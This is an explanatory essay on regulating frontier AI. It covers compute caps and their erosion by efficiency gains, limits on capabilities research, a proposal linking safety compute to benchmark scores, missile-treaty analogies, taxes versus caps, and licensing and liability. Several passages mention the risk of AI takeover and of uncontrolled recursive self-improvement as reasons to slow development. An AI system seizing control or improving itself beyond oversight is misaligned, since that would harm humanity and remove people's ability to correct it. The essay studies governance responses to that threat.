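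After three years, a developer that obeys the cap could build a model that would have needed 27 or 216 times as much compute in the first year. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that a tenfold increase in compute is worth six to ten months of progress by the leading models. If so, the developer would have gained 9 to 14 months of progress in the slower case and 14 to 23 in the faster one. The cap would therefore slow AI down but not hold capability at any particular level. A carbon cap would work the same way if each tonne of coal warmed the planet three to six times as much as it had the year before.

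A government could keep lowering the cap, but it would soon have to supervise far more people. With sixfold gains, the cap after three years would be too low to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Many universities and small companies can afford training runs of that size.

A cap on each training run might even speed up efficiency gains, since companies that couldn't build bigger models could use their spare chips to research better methods.

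### Limiting research instead

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would limit that research directly. In August 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four options for the American government:

- Temporarily ban any improvement in the most advanced models.
- Make companies use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers, perhaps 70%, and another share for safety research, perhaps 25%.
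- Let companies use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Limit the risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe a month.

Lifland and colleagues call the first three options imperfect proxies for risk and think the fourth would be best if officials could carry it out well. It would credit companies for choosing safer methods, even inefficient ones. But a 1% monthly risk adds up to 11% over a year and 45% over five. By the rule of three, it would take 25 years (300 months) without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a constant risk was no higher than 1% a month. Auditors would so have to rely on judgement, which Lifland and colleagues admit leaves the rule open to incompetent or malicious officials.

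In November Larsen and Dean proposed a narrower, more detailed plan. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and publish the share used for research to make models more capable. An independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. A later cap would force it to move most of the research compute to other uses. Anthropic has already published a breakdown of its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

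The auditors' hardest task would be deciding what counts as capabilities work. Better training software can also make safety experiments cheaper, and work that a company labels "safety" can make its products more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much than too little, and say that no definition can be perfect. Lifland and colleagues would avoid part of the problem by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company would then gain little by using that compute for hidden commercial research, because its rivals could read the results.

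Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. The delay may be limited because companies' total compute keeps growing. Cutting research from 64% to 15% of compute reduces it by a factor of a little over four. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, which brings research compute almost back to its level before the cap. A government that wanted a longer delay would then have to lower the cap.

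### A quarter of compute by 205 points

In ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong ties safety spending to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Companies would commit to using a quarter of their compute for safety by the time a model reaches 205 points, and more after that. The numbers come from comparisons with nuclear power and a large theft:

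1. Nuclear plants often put at least 20–30% of their capital costs into safety, so ptd picks 25%.
2. The Chernobyl disaster did about $700 billion of damage. The most damaging AI attack so far, ptd argues, was the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion.
3. The strongest public model at the time of the theft was GPT-6 Astra, with 169 points.
4. ptd assumes that every five points double the danger.

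Chernobyl did between 117 and 233 times as much damage as the theft, which is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings. Each doubling adds five points, so the score rises from 169 to between 203 and 208.

The five-point figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison of its index with METR's time horizon, and both measure ability, not danger. Epoch AI warns that other quantities may not rise in step with the index, and nobody has shown that a model that can do four-hour tasks is twice as dangerous as one limited to two-hour tasks.

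The threshold depends heavily on the assumption. The last column uses Epoch AI's figure for how fast the leading score has risen since September 2024 (14 points a year).

| Points per doubling of danger | Score at which damage would match Chernobyl's | Years from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190–193 | 1.5–1.7 |
| 5 | 203–208 | 2.5–2.8 |
| 10 | 238–248 | 4.9–5.6 |

If three points double the danger, companies would reach Chernobyl's level of damage about a year before the commitment took effect. If doubling takes ten points, the commitment would start more than two years early, which would be a much less serious mistake.

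The starting point is also weak, because GPT-6 Astra was the strongest public model when the theft happened, but the thieves may not have used it. If AI was responsible for only a third of the loss, the threshold would rise by another eight points. Lee's comparison gave the same model 166 points instead of 169, which would make it a third less dangerous on ptd's assumption. By 11 November, Mantell and Stewart were reporting 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2. ptd's rule would make that model twice as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, whatever safeguards Anthropic had put on it.

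The 25% figure has a similar weakness. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a second cooling pump reduces the chance of core damage, but nobody can say how much risk a quarter of a company's compute would remove. ptd admits that the doubling rule is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". The post's better argument is that a specific commitment made in advance would set a precedent for stricter ones, even if its numbers are wrong.

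### What missile treaties counted

Governments have limited dangerous things without a formula for the harm they could cause. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their launchers for long-range nuclear missiles, although neither country could convert a launcher into expected deaths. They chose launchers largely because each side could count the other's missile silos in satellite photographs, without sending inspectors.

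The launchers weren't equivalent. The agreement left the Soviet Union with more of them, which the United States accepted partly because it had an advantage in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Negotiators wanted each side to be confident that the other wouldn't race ahead, and they could achieve that without agreeing on how dangerous a launcher was.

The limit loosened the way a compute cap does. During the 1970s the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which could carry three warheads each. That could add 1,100 warheads without any new launchers. The Soviet Union also put several warheads on its missiles. START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as missiles and bombers. That change took 19 years, and AI developers can multiply what a FLOP achieves by far more than three in a fraction of that time.

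Compute would be easier to trace than many nuclear materials. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each type of equipment on the main nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield suggests an international agency to inspect AI developers and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections.

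Agreeing on the numbers would be harder. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. An equal cap would force deep cuts on American companies and perhaps none on Chinese ones, while a cap in proportion to current use would make the American lead permanent. Data centres also have civilian uses, unlike missile silos, and the same one can train a dangerous model or help a hospital read scans.

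### Buying time

A cap can also be useful if its only purpose is to slow AI down. The regulator then needs to know how compute affects the speed of research, which is much easier to estimate than how it affects harm. Larsen and Dean defend their plan this way. They think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something stronger.

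Some decisions about a slowdown don't depend on the size of the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and making models more capable. Gan asks whether compute for more safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the time when the researchers' chips can go to customers.

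Gan finds that the answer depends mainly on how many of those chips customers could use once the research ends. It stays the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%, so a regulator could decide who should pay without settling which figure is right. But extra safety research lowers the chance from 75% to 51% in the first case and from 25% to 14% in the second. The regulator would still need a view of the risk to decide whether that reduction is worth the lost services, and Gan's probabilities are judgements rather than measurements.

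People who want a slowdown also disagree about how long it should last. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. Dario Amodei opposes stopping AI development because authoritarian states might build AI first and because it has great benefits. Leicht thinks a pause would be a mistake if development later resumed in worse conditions, and prefers pacing. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

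A cap meant to keep risk below a certain level could fail for years without anyone noticing, whereas a cap meant to buy time is visibly failing if the leading models improve as fast as before.

### Taxes or caps?

Christoph replies to critics that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". A government could set the price directly with a tax, or cap the quantity and let trading determine the price. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these two options in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

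Suppose each tonne of a pollutant does $50 of damage. The regulator expects the first tonne to cost almost nothing to cut, and the cost of cutting another tonne to rise by $10 for every million tonnes cut. The best cut is 5 million tonnes, because at that point cutting another tonne costs $50, as much as the damage it prevents. The regulator can order that cut or charge a tax of $50 a tonne, and the result is the same if its estimate is right.

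Now suppose every tonne costs $20 more to cut than the regulator expected. Under the cap, companies still have to cut 5 million tonnes, and pay up to $70 to prevent $50 of damage. Under the tax, they stop at 3 million tonnes, which is the best cut at the new costs. The cap wastes $20 million. Weitzman's general result, for simple straight-line costs and benefits, is:

Advantage of a tax = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

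Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, c is how fast the cost of cutting the next tonne rises, and b is how fast the benefit of cutting it falls. The example has σ = 20, c = 10 and b = 0, which gives $20 million. A cap is better when b is larger than c, which means damage changes quickly with the amount of pollution. If cutting less than 4 million tonnes would kill every fish in a lake, the tax that led companies to stop at 3 million could be a disaster.

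This seems to favour caps for AI, where damage might jump once models reach some level of ability. But the result depends on how well the regulator knows where the jump is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the regulator divides capability into 100 steps:

- If the jump must be somewhere between steps 41 and 44, the first 40 steps are safe and each of the next four adds a 25% chance of catastrophe, or $250 billion of expected damage. The regulator should set a cap at 40.
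- If the jump could equally well be at any of the 100 steps, each one adds a 1% chance, or $10 billion of expected damage. Expected damage then rises steadily, and Weitzman's argument favours a tax of $10 billion a step.

Not knowing where the danger lies therefore weakens the economic case for a cap. A government might still prefer a cap to a tax, because a company that expected to earn $50 billion from the next step would pay the tax and carry on. Society could not undo a catastrophe afterwards, and no tax rate makes sense if the worst outcome is human extinction.

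Both policies also assume that the regulator can measure the steps. A cap on FLOP limits compute but not capability, so it can't guarantee that models stay below step 40. A tax on FLOP rewards companies for getting more capability from less compute, which could bring the jump closer.

Some schemes are meant to reward companies for using less compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market that encourages efficient AI, so that academics and small companies can take part and AI uses less energy. If a company trained an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, that market would be working as intended. In a scheme meant to limit dangerous capabilities, the same company would need a tenth of the permits for a model that was just as dangerous. An imperfect price can be better than no price, but only if the cheapest way to avoid paying it also reduces the harm.

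### Rules that need no common unit

Governments can also regulate AI without adding up risk from different sources.

| Rule | What officials have to decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Whether a safeguard is in place and works | Covers only dangers people already know about |
| Licensing | Whether a particular model is safe enough | Depends on the officials' judgement |
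| Liability | Whether a system caused harm, and what it cost | Acts after the harm |
| Limits on an activity | Whether a company did something | Companies may relabel the activity |

Required safeguards suit dangers with a known remedy. A regulator can order companies to protect a model's weights from theft or to test whether their filters block requests about weapons. It can then check each company separately, without having to calculate how much filtering would offset the theft of a model.

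Licensing lets officials consider each case as a whole. Belfield suggests that large training runs might eventually need prior approval, as rocket launches and some biological experiments already do, and that releases might need it too. Aguirre proposes stricter requirements for systems that combine high intelligence, wide generality and the ability to act alone. A system with only one of these properties might need little or no approval, while one with all three would need an approved safety plan before training. But some of Aguirre's licences would require a developer to show that the risk of major harm is below an "authorized" level, so officials would still need a number for risk, though only for one model at a time.

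A licensing law also has to specify who needs a licence. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. They argue that AI products now combine several models with other software, and that a legal definition based on a model's training compute may quickly go out of date. A company-wide rule would also cover dangerous experiments on models that never go on sale.

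Liability leaves the measurement to courts, which put a price on each harm after it happens. For the most dangerous systems, Aguirre would hold companies responsible even if they had been careful, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. Developers of weaker or narrower systems would still pay only if they were at fault. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. It works poorly for catastrophes, because a company worth $100 billion that does $1 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. Aguirre accepts that liability can't replace regulation for risks on that scale.

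Limits on particular activities can be the easiest to state. Under Lifland and colleagues' nine-month rule, an auditor would check when a model finished training and whether the company was using it for AI research. California's November review recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Neither limit requires scoring a model, but auditors would need to see all of a company's computers to enforce either one. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise use chips the auditors didn't know about to break almost any such limit. Regulators may therefore need an accurate count of compute even if they never use it to measure risk.
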